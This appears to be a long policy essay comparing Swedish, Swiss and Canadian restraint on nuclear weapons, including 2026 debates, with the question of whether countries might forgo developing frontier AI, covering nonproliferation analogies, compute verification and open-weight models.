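Swedish politicians put off the decision three times in four years, and their reasons gradually changed. In February 1956, Prime Minister Tage Erlander argued mainly that the government knew too little about making a bomb, an objection that more research could remove. By 1958 FOA thought it knew enough, but the government maintained in its bill that year that research had not yet reached the level needed for a decision. In the debate that followed, the main argument for waiting was international developments in nuclear weapons.

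In December 1959 Erlander's party committee made the decision on nuclear weapons depend on the international situation. Research could not show whether Sweden would be safe without them, so the postponement no longer had an obvious end. The policy became known as "freedom of action".

Supporters of the bomb could accept postponement because they lost little time by waiting. Under FOA's plan of July 1958, a decision in 1959 to go ahead would have produced the first 10 kilograms of plutonium only in 1965. The reactors had to be built first, and the civilian programme was working on those anyway. In 1955 Torsten Magnusson had also said that most of the spending, plants and experience would be useful for civilian energy even if Sweden never made a weapon. In 1958 the Conservatives declared support for tactical nuclear weapons but did not press for a final decision.

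Opponents gained a few more years without a bomb to campaign at home and work for disarmament abroad. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that a decision would be premature. Both sides could hope to gain from waiting, whereas a vote would have meant immediate defeat for one of them.

The government also made sure both sides got something. For the budget year 1960–61, FOA asked for an extra 5.6 million kronor to prepare the design of a nuclear device. The defence minister, Sven Andersson, refused because this would conflict with the 1958 decision, but in the same bill he called the permitted research on protection too narrow and promised to widen it. Even the officers who planned the hundred weapons in 1962 were content to wait for a final decision.

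### Hedging

Scholars call this kind of behaviour nuclear hedging. Ariel Levite's article *Never Say Never Again* (winter 2002–03) used the term for a national strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and rolling a programme back. Levite, a senior official of Israel's atomic energy commission from 2002 to 2007, thought hedging helped explain why the 1960s forecasts of dozens of nuclear states had proved wrong, but he gave most of the credit to a political climate that the United States had created.

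Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, describes four ways to pursue a nuclear weapon: hedging, sprinting for it openly, hiding the work, and working under a great power's protection. His later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, divides hedgers into three groups. Technical hedgers, such as Argentina and Brazil, have much of the technology but no pressing threat. Insurance hedgers, such as Japan and West Germany, face a serious threat and worry that their nuclear-armed ally might abandon them. Hard hedgers face a serious threat without such an ally, and cannot agree at home on whether to build the weapon.

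Narang classifies Sweden and Switzerland as hard hedgers. Switzer's (2024) review of his book, *Seeking The Bomb*, reports his view that doubt about whether a bomb would deter an attack or make their situation less stable held them back more than technical problems or foreign interference did. If so, the postponements resulted mostly from disagreement. This explanation fits Sweden better than Switzerland, which had no enrichment plant or finished weapon design, so technical problems were a large part of its difficulty.

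According to MIT News, Narang's model correctly predicts more than 85 per cent of the historical cases. Switzer regards it as a useful rule of thumb that is less rigorous than it looks. The model does not explain in general how countries reach domestic agreement, even though that agreement separates a hard hedger from a state that goes ahead. It also starts with a state that has already decided to develop nuclear weapons, a decision neither the Swedish nor the Swiss government ever made. Narang told MIT News that hedgers "don't know if they want it yet", which describes these two governments better.

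The word "strategy" may also overstate how much these governments planned. In a later chapter, *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, Levite (2019) warns that analysts have often read a wish for nuclear weapons into activities that had other motives. The Swedish officers of 1962 were certainly hedging, since they wrote down a plan for shortening the path to a bomb. Erlander approved much of the same work, but he was also trying to keep his party together, and he might have chosen delay even if it had done nothing for Sweden's ability to build a weapon.

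### Whether waiting led away from the bomb

Sweden moved technically closer to a bomb while it postponed the decision. In 1955 Magnusson expected a weapon to take eight to ten years from the decision to build one. The military's estimate was seven years in 1963 and five and a half in 1965, mainly because Swedish knowledge was growing faster. Over ten years of postponement, preparations had thus cut the time needed to build a bomb by perhaps three or four years. Narang's article details India's "long march" to nuclear weapons, which shows that a slow approach can end with a bomb.

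Delay made a Swedish bomb less likely because conditions changed in the meantime. By the mid-1960s public opinion had turned against the bomb, and the civilian programme was moving to imported fuel that Sweden could not use for weapons. Levite writes, more generally, that the long development of nuclear programmes gives others a chance to influence the outcome. But postponement alone is a weak explanation, because if the Soviet Union had become more threatening during those years, the same delay might have ended in a decision to build.

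While the civilian programme was developing suitable reactors, ministers could also keep the option open at little expense and without deciding anything. By 1965 they no longer could. At a meeting in March, the chiefs of staff heard that "freedom of action" had become too vague to plan by. Late that year, the Chief of the Defence Staff suggested that if the politicians refused to allow more preparations, it might be time to ask whether the research still needed as much money.

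The government did refuse, in its 1966 budget. Its reluctance to decide, which had kept a bomb possible for ten years, was now enough to end that possibility. By March 1967 FOA's planners regarded the freedom-of-action approach as obsolete. The share of the institute's research devoted to nuclear weapons fell from 26.5 per cent in 1965–66 to 20 per cent two years later.

The Swiss cabinet postponed the question with far fewer resources than Sweden. It had a single specialist, while Sweden planned 283 staff for its protection programme. Switzerland therefore gained far less from waiting. Its option also lapsed in a more literal sense than Sweden's, because the Federal Council never withdrew its 1958 declaration that the army needed nuclear weapons, even when it signed the treaty.

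## Which explanation fits best, judged by other countries, timing and the debates of 2026

Each of the four explanations fits some of what happened in Canada, Sweden or Switzerland, so the table compares them on two narrower tests. An explanation is marked "outcome" if it would have led an informed observer in the mid-1950s to expect that the country would never have a bomb, and "date" if the cause it names changed shortly before the country gave the bomb up. The dates to explain are 1965 to 1968 in Sweden and 1964 to 1969 in Switzerland. Canada never started a programme, so its only date is C.D. Howe's statement to Parliament in December 1945.

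| Explanation | Canada | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| American protection | Outcome. Not the date, since no enemy had a bomb in 1945 | Outcome, if the danger was only moderate, and roughly the date | Outcome. Not the date, since interest peaked when NATO already surrounded the country |
| American pressure and control of supplies | Neither | Date only. Sweden could still have built a separate plutonium reactor | Neither. Swiss officials themselves refused to pay for centrifuges |
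| Domestic politics and self-image | Outcome, through its leaders' modest ambitions | Outcome and date | Date only. In 1958 ministers thought neutrality called for a bomb |
| Cost and postponement | Neither | Date only. The same delay could have ended in a bomb | Outcome and date |

American protection predicts the outcome in all three countries, but it predicts the date only for Sweden, and only roughly. This is unsurprising, because that protection changed slowly. Budget quarrels, the Mirage affair and cheap American fuel changed the situation within a few years, so they explain the dates better.

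Some of these marks are generous. T.V. Paul already knew that Sweden had abstained when he classed its region as one of moderate conflict, and scholars have inferred Canadian leaders' modest ambitions partly from the fact that Canada built no nuclear weapons. The protection view would be stronger for Sweden if Washington had told Stockholm what it intended. OSW's *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026) states that Sweden secretly received American assurances in the 1960s, including nuclear guarantees, but it cites no document. Jonter found no evidence of such a message.

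A more basic weakness of the table is that all three countries ended up without a bomb. A theory that no country ever builds one would get every outcome right. The table would need to include countries that did build one to show that this theory is wrong.

### Three countries that built the bomb

Britain is the natural comparison for Canada, because the McMahon Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with either country. The Canadian government barely reacted, but a small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. This counts against the supply explanation, because the American refusal to share information strengthened the case for a British bomb.

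Britain is also evidence against the cost explanation, because national pride seems to have mattered more there than the price. The country was close to bankruptcy after the war, and at a meeting in October 1946 two ministers responsible for the economy, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, argued that it could not afford the proposed enrichment plant. One official recalled that Ernest Bevin arrived late and changed the direction of the meeting by demanding a bomb with a Union Jack on it.

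The protection view fits Britain's decision to build nuclear weapons better than it fits what Britain did later. In January 1947 NATO was still two years away, and the British government had some reason to doubt American help because it had just lost American cooperation. But Britain carried on after 1949, when it had NATO's guarantee, and still has nuclear weapons. Paul exempts great powers from his theory, but Britain was losing that status, and its ministers' determination to keep it fits the self-image explanation well.

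France did almost what Sweden had planned to do. It built reactors that ran on natural uranium, and for several years its ministers avoided a formal decision on building a bomb while officials did the preparatory work. Unlike Sweden, France completed the plants. Its first plutonium reactor at Marcoule started in 1956, and a reprocessing plant followed in 1958. When a prime minister finally ordered a test, in April 1958, the material was nearly ready, and France exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Postponing the decision therefore makes a bomb less likely only if the expensive plants are not built in the meantime.

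France's loss of trust in the American nuclear umbrella is the usual explanation for its bomb, but it explains why France built an arsenal better than why France had the option to build one. France decided to build the Marcoule reactors in 1952, before either of the two events that gave it good reason for doubt. In the Suez crisis of 1956 the United States forced its British and French allies to withdraw from Egypt, and from 1957 it became clear that Soviet missiles would soon reach American cities. France's doubts do support a narrower form of the protection view, in which a promise of protection restrains a country only as long as its leaders believe it.

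Of the three, India best supports the protection view. It lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. India sought guarantees from the existing nuclear powers but got none it felt it could rely on. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. India was far poorer than Sweden or Switzerland, which is further evidence that cost does not stop a government with a strong enough motive.

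India's case also weakens the idea that a country's reputation for disarmament keeps it from building a bomb. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, almost three years before Sweden proposed a pause at the United Nations. The Chinese threat doesn't explain the timing of India's tests very well either. India first tested a decade after China did, then waited another 24 years before testing again and declaring itself a nuclear power.

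### The forecast of eight new nuclear states

In early 1963 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, gave President Kennedy the secret study behind the president's public warning about the spread of nuclear weapons. As Robichaud recounts in Asterisk, the study listed eight states that might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara thought many more could follow soon after, because the cost of the weapons might fall by a factor of two to five.

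Of the eight countries compared here, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads, which it dismantled in 1989. None of these four had an American promise of protection. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built nuclear weapons, and all but Sweden were formal American allies.

This is some of the best evidence for the protection view, though it covers only eight countries. Protection is also hard to separate from pressure here, because Washington expected the allies it protected to forgo nuclear weapons. McNamara does not seem to have judged by capability alone, since his list left out Canada, which had far more plutonium than Sweden.

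Other forecasters were at least as pessimistic. Robichaud cites a survey by Moeed Yusuf, who found that the overwhelming majority of classified and academic studies between 1949 and 1964 treated the spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Since then, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built them.

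These forecasts may have been wrong partly because governments acted on them. The United States and the Soviet Union expected a wave of new nuclear states and worked together on the treaty to prevent it. After 1974, exporting countries tightened their rules for the same reason. The failed forecasts therefore do not show that the danger was imaginary.

### What the record of abandoned programmes can show

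Bleek's figures show roughly where countries stopped. Of the 31 that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 14 never launched one, seven launched one but did not acquire deliverable weapons, and ten acquired them. Two-thirds of the countries that stopped short did so before launching a programme, while more than half of those that launched one acquired deliverable weapons. Under the definition Jonter uses, Sweden is among the 14 that never launched a programme.

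Restraint probably works best early, but the figures do not prove it. Countries with the strongest motives were more likely to launch a programme, so they might have been hard to stop at any stage. The dataset also leaves out every country that never explored a programme. Studying only abandoned programmes would miss the countries where nobody with power raised the question, which may include Canada.

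Drawing lessons only from countries that abstained carries a similar danger. Their histories can show that a condition is not necessary for restraint. Sweden abstained without a formal promise of protection, and Canada abstained although it had its own uranium and heavy water, so neither a promise nor a shortage of supplies is necessary. Testing whether a condition is sufficient also requires looking at countries that built weapons. Canada, Denmark and Norway abstained under American protection, but Britain and France built weapons despite having it. Sweden abstained after years of postponement, but French ministers also postponed, and France still built weapons.

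With these other countries included, the protection view fits best, provided it covers any country without a pressing need for a bomb. That would include Switzerland, which had no promise of protection but lay behind several NATO armies. This broader version separates India, China and Israel from most of the countries that abstained. It explains Britain and France less well, because national pride also has to be part of the explanation there.

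The protection view also does not fully explain how each country reached its decision. The main additional factors were the split among the Swedish Social Democrats and the Mirage affair in Switzerland. American control of supplies is the weakest of the four explanations for the original choices, although it made Sweden's choice easier to maintain.

### Canada and Switzerland in 2026

If American protection kept capable countries from wanting a bomb, doubts about that protection should make them more interested in one. The events of 2026 allow a partial test. President Trump had threatened not to defend NATO allies that spent too little on their forces, and had tried to obtain Greenland from Denmark before backing down. He had also talked repeatedly of making Canada the 51st state.

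On 2 February Wayne Eyre, a former chief of the Canadian defence staff, told an audience in Ottawa that Canada should not rule out acquiring nuclear weapons. According to press reports summarised in paNOW's *Ottawa remains opposed to acquiring nuclear weapons, minister says* (2026), Eyre said that Canada might never have true strategic independence without its own deterrent, but he did not think it should acquire one now.

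Defence Minister David McGuinty rejected it the next day, saying that Canada had "absolutely no intention" of acquiring nuclear weapons. He first cited the treaties Canada had signed that forbid them. He also told reporters that Canada was rebuilding its conventional forces, which would let it operate independently of the United States (Global News, *Canada has no nuclear weapons. After Trump's Greenland threats, should it?*).

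Canada has much of what it would need to build nuclear weapons. Julian Spencer-Churchill, a political scientist at Concordia University, writes in Policy Options that it has the facilities and skills to develop even thermonuclear weapons. It mines about 15 per cent of the world's uranium and has 19 CANDU reactors. It lacks much the same things as it did in the 1950s. In an article summarised in the UBC School of Public Policy and Global Affairs' *Nuclear Ambitions, Nuclear Consequences*, two of the school's professors, Allison Macfarlane and Hugh Gusterson, say Canada would have to build enrichment and reprocessing plants, weapons factories, an underground test site and missiles. They note that one enrichment plant in New Mexico cost 5 billion US dollars. Canada would also have to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

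Spencer-Churchill thinks a Canadian programme would be impossible to hide, because plutonium production releases krypton-85, a gas that other countries can easily detect. He also thinks the programme would probably provoke the United States to intervene. Alexander Lanoszka, who studies international security at the University of Waterloo, told Global News that Canada would probably need American suppliers for its delivery systems, and that Washington would be very reluctant to help. Being next to the United States gave Canada protection in the Cold War, whether or not Canada wanted it, but now also makes a Canadian bomb dangerous to attempt, even for someone who no longer trusts the Americans. McGuinty's answer is therefore weak evidence that Canada still feels protected.

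Canadian policy did not move towards disarmament either. In *Doomsday Clock set at 85 Seconds to Midnight*, the MP Heather McPherson (2026) complains that Canada sent nobody to the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

Switzerland belongs to no alliance, but it would become less safe if NATO weakened around it. Its official position has not changed. The Swiss government's *Nuclear non-proliferation* (2026), published on 1 February, calls non-proliferation a priority and warns that the spread of nuclear weapons to more states would have serious consequences for security. This general policy statement does not address that winter's debate, so it is weak evidence of what Swiss officials would do if American protection of Europe ended.

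### Sweden looks for another umbrella

Sweden had the liveliest debate of the three. In 2025 the chief of defence, General Michael Claesson, dismissed rumours of a new weapons programme, saying that NATO's deterrence left "no further need for any arrangement that includes nuclear weapons" (The Daily Signal, *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*). By February 2026 he was suggesting that Sweden should consider a European deterrent, to depend less on the United States.

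Others went further. On 10 January the newspaper Dagens Nyheter published an article calling for a debate about nuclear weapons in Northern Europe, with Sweden in a leading role. According to OSW, the article expressed concern about American unpredictability and about who might come to power in France and Britain. In August Jimmie Åkesson, leader of the Sweden Democrats, then the second-largest party in parliament, called for Sweden to revive its nuclear programme and consider a weapon of its own. Zhuravlov (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report for the Ukrainian outlet DSnews, describes this as the most far-reaching proposal from a leading politician.

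Meanwhile, the government sought protection from other countries' nuclear weapons. Before joining NATO in 2024, Sweden had relied for years on what the International Centre for Defence and Security's *Small States Series. Sweden in Turbulent Times* (2026) calls an extensive set of bilateral and multilateral agreements. As a member, it took a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, and in October 2025 Swedish fighter jets practised escorting the alliance's nuclear missions for the first time. In January 2026 Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson revealed what Breaking Defense (2026) described as very early discussions with France and Britain about nuclear cooperation.

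The French talks soon became more formal. On 2 March President Emmanuel Macron announced dialogues with European partners on "forward deterrence", a plan to involve them more closely in French nuclear strategy. Kristersson and the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, agreed to take part but said in a joint statement quoted by Nordic Defence Sector that NATO remained the foundation of Europe's deterrence. French and Swedish officials held their first nuclear steering group in Paris on 23 April. *Sweden and France held a meeting in the Nuclear Steering Group* (2026), from the Swedish Prime Minister's Office, says they established a roadmap but does not describe it. When Macron visited Sweden in late August to sign a deal for four frigates, French officials expected the two leaders to discuss Sweden's part in the plan, according to KLKN-TV's *France to supply Sweden with 4 frigates*.

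None of this is a French promise to defend Sweden with nuclear weapons. Sweden's rules have changed less than the debate might suggest. In February, aboard a French aircraft carrier, Kristersson repeated that Sweden does not allow nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime, but told reporters that a war would be "a completely different situation", SpaceWar reported. Finland went further in June, when it repealed its 1987 ban on importing and storing nuclear weapons.

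The Swedish policy seems likely to continue. Kristersson presented a new government on 4 December (Regeringskansliet, *Sveriges nya regering*, 2026), and Pål Jonson remains defence minister. Jonson is due in Paris for defence talks on 8 December (Regeringskansliet, *Försvarssamarbetet med Frankrike i fokus*, 2026).

All this is fairly good evidence for the protection view. In 1954 the Supreme Commander wanted a Swedish bomb partly because Sweden could not count on outside help. When American help became doubtful again, the government looked for a second protector before it considered a bomb. Oddly, that protector is France, which would not rely on another country's nuclear protection itself. Swedes now have to ask whether France would risk a nuclear attack on Paris to defend Stockholm.

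But the government also had fewer alternatives than its predecessors. It would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build a bomb, and OSW notes that Sweden lacks key parts of the nuclear fuel cycle. It has three nuclear power plants and a fuel factory at Västerås but does not enrich uranium. Sweden's choice of light-water reactors in the 1960s is one reason it would now find it hard to return to a weapons programme.

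Public opinion gives the protection view less support. A Novus poll in January 2026 found 17 per cent of Swedes in favour of a Swedish bomb and 68 per cent against, nearly the same as in 1965. A larger share, 41 per cent, would accept American nuclear weapons in Sweden, but 55 per cent would not.

*Har svenskarna slutat ängslas och lärt sig älska bomben?* (Cassel, Rönnerstrand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,776 answers to a 2025 survey by the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg. Only 13 per cent of respondents thought it was a good idea for Sweden to acquire nuclear weapons, and half thought it was a very bad one. Support was lower among those very worried about Russia (12 per cent) than among those not worried at all (22 per cent), though the second group had only 50 people. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of attack made people want a bomb.

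The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for age, education, political views and trust in other people. Worry about nuclear war was associated with slightly more support for a bomb, but politics and trust mattered more. Support reached 36 per cent among right-wing men under 30 and 27 per cent among people of any age who distrust others. Cassel and colleagues conclude that attitudes to the bomb mainly reflect political outlook, although their full model explains only 12 per cent of the variation. The analysis also omits confidence in NATO. A Swede who fears Russia but trusts the alliance has little reason to want a Swedish bomb, which is consistent with the protection view.

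## Whether frontier AI is enough like the bomb for the comparison to hold

The history of Canada, Sweden and Switzerland can inform decisions about frontier AI only if frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that mattered to those governments. Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

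### What researchers use the comparison for

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports that combined AI with terms such as "nonproliferation" and "Atoms for Peace", then followed up their references. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She left out those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. The remaining 43 cover four areas:

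- The early years of a powerful technology. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got past the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He infers that an AI developer could not count on a long secret lead in which to make its system safe.
- International security. One model of a race between developers suggests that work on safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages them to deploy less mature systems sooner.
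- International institutions. Many authors consider the IAEA as a model for an AI agency, but most of them stress its limits.
- Domestic safety rules. These authors look at nuclear power stations more than weapons, and are fairly optimistic that regulators can adapt what works there.

Critics object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for such lessons to apply. Hatz replies that most uses of the comparison do not need close similarity. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from plans that failed, and point out that governments once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body. Sometimes they can learn from a difference, as when a nuclear policy worked for a reason that does not apply to AI.

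This is a good defence of the comparison as a source of ideas, but it is less helpful for judging whether a particular lesson is right. The claim that a capable country might forgo frontier AI because Sweden gave up the bomb is a prediction, and the similarities do matter for predictions. Her selection rules also favoured authors who found nuclear history useful, since someone who rejects the comparison outright would rarely base recommendations on it. Most of the works she describes study the superpowers, treaties and agencies.

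### The case against the nonproliferation model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has too little in common with the bomb for the comparison to hold. They describe AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon. By contrast, nuclear fission supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and its main geopolitical use is the bomb.

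They also argue that AI needs nothing that a few states can keep from everyone else. They call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have moved advanced chips to China on a large scale, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

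Finally, Horowitz and Kahn think even a crude bomb changes a country's standing, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They would rather model AI governance on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration or the International Civil Aviation Organization.

In their argument about inputs, Horowitz and Kahn hold chip controls to a higher standard than nuclear controls ever met. Canada and Sweden both had their own uranium. Sweden lacked the plants to turn it into weapons material, and chips are likewise scarce because few companies can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists further parallels: chips and nuclear material both require large investments, can be counted, and come from a concentrated supply chain. American fuel policy never made it impossible for Sweden to build nuclear weapons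 either, but it made nuclear independence harder while support for the bomb was weakening. Horowitz and Kahn concede that export controls gain time, which mattered a great deal in Sweden.

The contrast between the bomb's sudden value and AI's gradual value is also overstated for these countries. Swedish officers planned a hundred weapons, and the Swiss Chief of the General Staff thought fifty too few to justify the investment. Neither wanted a single crude bomb for its own sake, though a poor, isolated state that fears invasion might.

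Their hardest argument to answer is that AI is useful almost everywhere. This affects how much a state gives up by abstaining, which was very little in the nuclear case.

More than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy discussed the comparison at a meeting in Washington in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises the discussion, calls the analogy "informative and incomplete". The participants agreed with much of Horowitz and Kahn's argument. They doubted that anyone could create a full AI counterpart to the nonproliferation regime, and noted that private companies lead AI research, whereas governments built the bomb. But they thought nuclear history was useful, and suggested starting with small agreements and shared norms. Their doubts about copying the regime carry some weight because the Future of Life Institute,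 which funded the meeting, campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI.

### Whether a country can have the benefits without the danger

Sweden and Switzerland gave up the bomb and kept nuclear electricity, and the cheapest reactors for that purpose were also less useful for weapons.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI has no counterpart to this. A model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison, and nobody can build a model that does only the first. They overstate the contrast a little when they write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since Sweden designed a reprocessing plant partly for its power industry. But the finished products of civilian and military nuclear work, power stations and bombs, were easy to tell apart, whereas an AI company may sell the same model to a hospital and an army.

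A country that wants the civilian benefits of frontier AI therefore has to use a model that someone else has developed, much as Sweden bought enriched uranium from the United States. It cannot get those benefits by developing a harmless version itself.

### Where the line is and who would notice

A government knows whether it has a nuclear weapon, as Canada's cabinet did in 1950 without ever having debated the subject. It was much less clear whether a country was working toward one, as Sweden's "protection research" shows, but inspectors could agree on how much plutonium was enough to worry about. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that physics largely determines these amounts. He thinks it is much harder to say how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous, because data, training methods and the system's design also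 matter.

"Frontier" is also a relative term. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary next year, so a country could stop being a frontier developer without deciding to, just by improving its models more slowly than others do. Negotiators would have to choose a specific threshold and keep revising it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a rule that caps computer code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and sets a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. Such a rule is far more arbitrary than a ban on exploding a bomb, and a company could dispute it for months.

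Outsiders would also find it harder to detect a breach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that border guards can detect radioactive material but not chips, and anyone with access to a trained model can copy it. Nuclear detection was imperfect too. In 1949, American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet test, but analysts disagreed about their cause, and President Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Panda expects that news of a major AI breakthrough could also spread slowly, since there might be no explosion to reveal it.

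Mauricio Baker, whose study of arms control Hatz reviews, is more hopeful. He argues that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level they have handled in the nuclear field if they concentrated on chips and developed their methods early. This seems plausible for the largest training projects, which need big data centres, but less so as developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips.

The nuclear record is also a reason not to expect too much from detection alone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that enforcing nonproliferation has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military conflict.

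### What abstaining costs

A bomb earns no money, and Sweden's power companies preferred cheap imported fuel to the independence a bomb required. The country's strongest commercial interests therefore had little reason to defend the bomb.

Commercial interests favour developing AI. The Federation of American Scientists puts current investment in AI data centres at more than 400 billion dollars, compared with less than 50 billion for the Manhattan Project, and companies expect to earn that money back. In 2023, according to Klyman and Piliero, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. To forgo frontier AI, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling a product that customers want, which no Swedish minister had to do to forgo nuclear weapons.

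The commercial value of frontier AI is probably the largest difference between AI and the three nuclear cases, and it makes abstention less likely. A country with a leading developer would lose an enormous amount by abstaining. A country whose companies are far behind would lose less, because it would give up only a small chance of winning a very expensive race, and its companies could still earn money by applying other developers' models.

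### Whether a country can change its mind later

Countries that kept the option of building nuclear weapons lost little by waiting. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, so a country that waited ten years could build the same weapon with better knowledge. Sweden's estimates of the time it needed to build a bomb even got shorter while it waited.

A country that waits to develop frontier AI has to catch up with models that keep improving. Federico Magnolfi, who works for a Swiss AI company, estimated that Switzerland's national model was about two years behind the best American ones when it launched in 2025. He told Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, that two years is "enormous in a sector that advances every three months". Closing the gap would take more computing power, more money and repeated rounds of training.

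How much this matters depends on what a government wants. A government that wants a particular ability, such as reliable translation, may even save money by waiting, because older abilities become cheaper. But if it wants to keep up with a rival, its position worsens with every year it waits.

A country would lose most by waiting if the first developer of a far more capable system gained a lasting advantage. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, could give such an advantage, though in 2025 they considered the concept ambiguous and unproven. A government that takes the possibility seriously has a much weaker case for postponement than Prime Minister Erlander had. A government that put off developing frontier AI would have to assume that no rival was about to gain a lead it could not later close.

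### What the three countries can build now

None of the three countries appears able to build frontier AI with the resources it has committed so far.

Canada is the closest of the three to building frontier AI. On 29 October 2026 its government announced that it would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI to businesses. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that Cohere is valued at $36 billion and quotes its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who calls it the largest AI company outside the United States and China. Its size does not show that its models match the best ones. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise to stay Canadian* (Potter, 2026) reports that the government's money is part of a funding round that Cohere says could reach $7 billion. Cohere plans to spend $4 billion on research and infrastructure by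 the end of 2031. Even if that figure is in US dollars, it is at most 1 per cent of current worldwide investment in data centres.

Switzerland has Apertus, an AI model that two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre developed and made available for anyone to use. Its developers released version 1.5 in July 2026. In their own published tests, the largest original version scores well below other freely available models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources for AI, so the team could not easily train a much bigger model. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models".

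Sweden's national project, SE.LLMA, is smaller still. It began in February 2026 and aims to produce models that handle Sweden's language and institutions well. Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *New initiative aims to give Sweden its own large-scale AI language model* (2026) gives the budget as up to 30 million kronor, possibly rising to 40 million, plus time on a supercomputer. Swedish researchers wanted three times as much for a prototype bomb in 1958, even before adjusting for inflation. Sara Mazur, the foundation's director, said the model would build on existing ones, according to The Star's *Sweden to develop home-grown AI model in Swedish* (2026).

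None of this should count as restraint, just as Switzerland's not building a bomb shouldn't for the years before it had uranium. When a country lacks the chips and money for frontier AI, its not building it is no evidence of what it would do if it had them. Schlag's statement may reflect a real preference for open, trustworthy models, but a team without the means to compete would probably say much the same. The preference would be tested if training became far cheaper or if several countries pooled their resources. Cohere has already taken a step towards pooling by agreeing to join forces with the German developer Aleph Alpha, with headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin.

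All three countries are rich and have excellent computer scientists, so they could probably do more than they are doing. They might reach the frontier after some years of very high spending, which would count as latency under a loose definition. But they would need to buy most of the chips from an American company, which would leave them more dependent on the United States than Sweden was for heavy water.

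Today, the United States and China are the countries that can clearly choose whether to build frontier AI. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the two had more than two-thirds of the computing power needed for advanced AI. Their position resembles that of the countries that built the bomb and then asked others not to. Canada, Sweden and Switzerland therefore offer better evidence about how a second rank of capable countries might behave than about how the leaders might.

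### Using frontier AI without developing it

A country can forgo developing frontier AI and still use it, because its hospitals, companies and armed forces can pay for access to foreign models over the internet. Most countries already do this, and few would call it a sacrifice.

The closest nuclear parallel to buying AI from a foreign supplier is Canada's reliance on American warheads, which it could never use alone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the American developer Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher, writes in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Foreign customers lost access because of a decision in Washington in which they had no say.

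Open-weight models reduce this risk. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run a copy that nobody can switch off from abroad. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the open-source community "perhaps several months behind the frontier". For most civilian purposes, a country that builds no models of its own could therefore get for free roughly what the leading companies were selling earlier in the year.

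This means a country loses much less by abstaining than one would expect from the investment figures. Horowitz and Kahn add that if such models are good enough for most business and military uses, states have less reason to stockpile chips. Nuclear weapons had no equivalent, since no government ever published a working bomb design for others to copy.

However, open-weight models also reduce the benefit of a country's restraint. If a dangerous ability becomes freely available within months, another country's decision not to develop it does little to delay its spread. Klyman and Piliero warn that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain as a template for conditional access to AI, but a country that has already downloaded a model has no need to accept a supplier's conditions.

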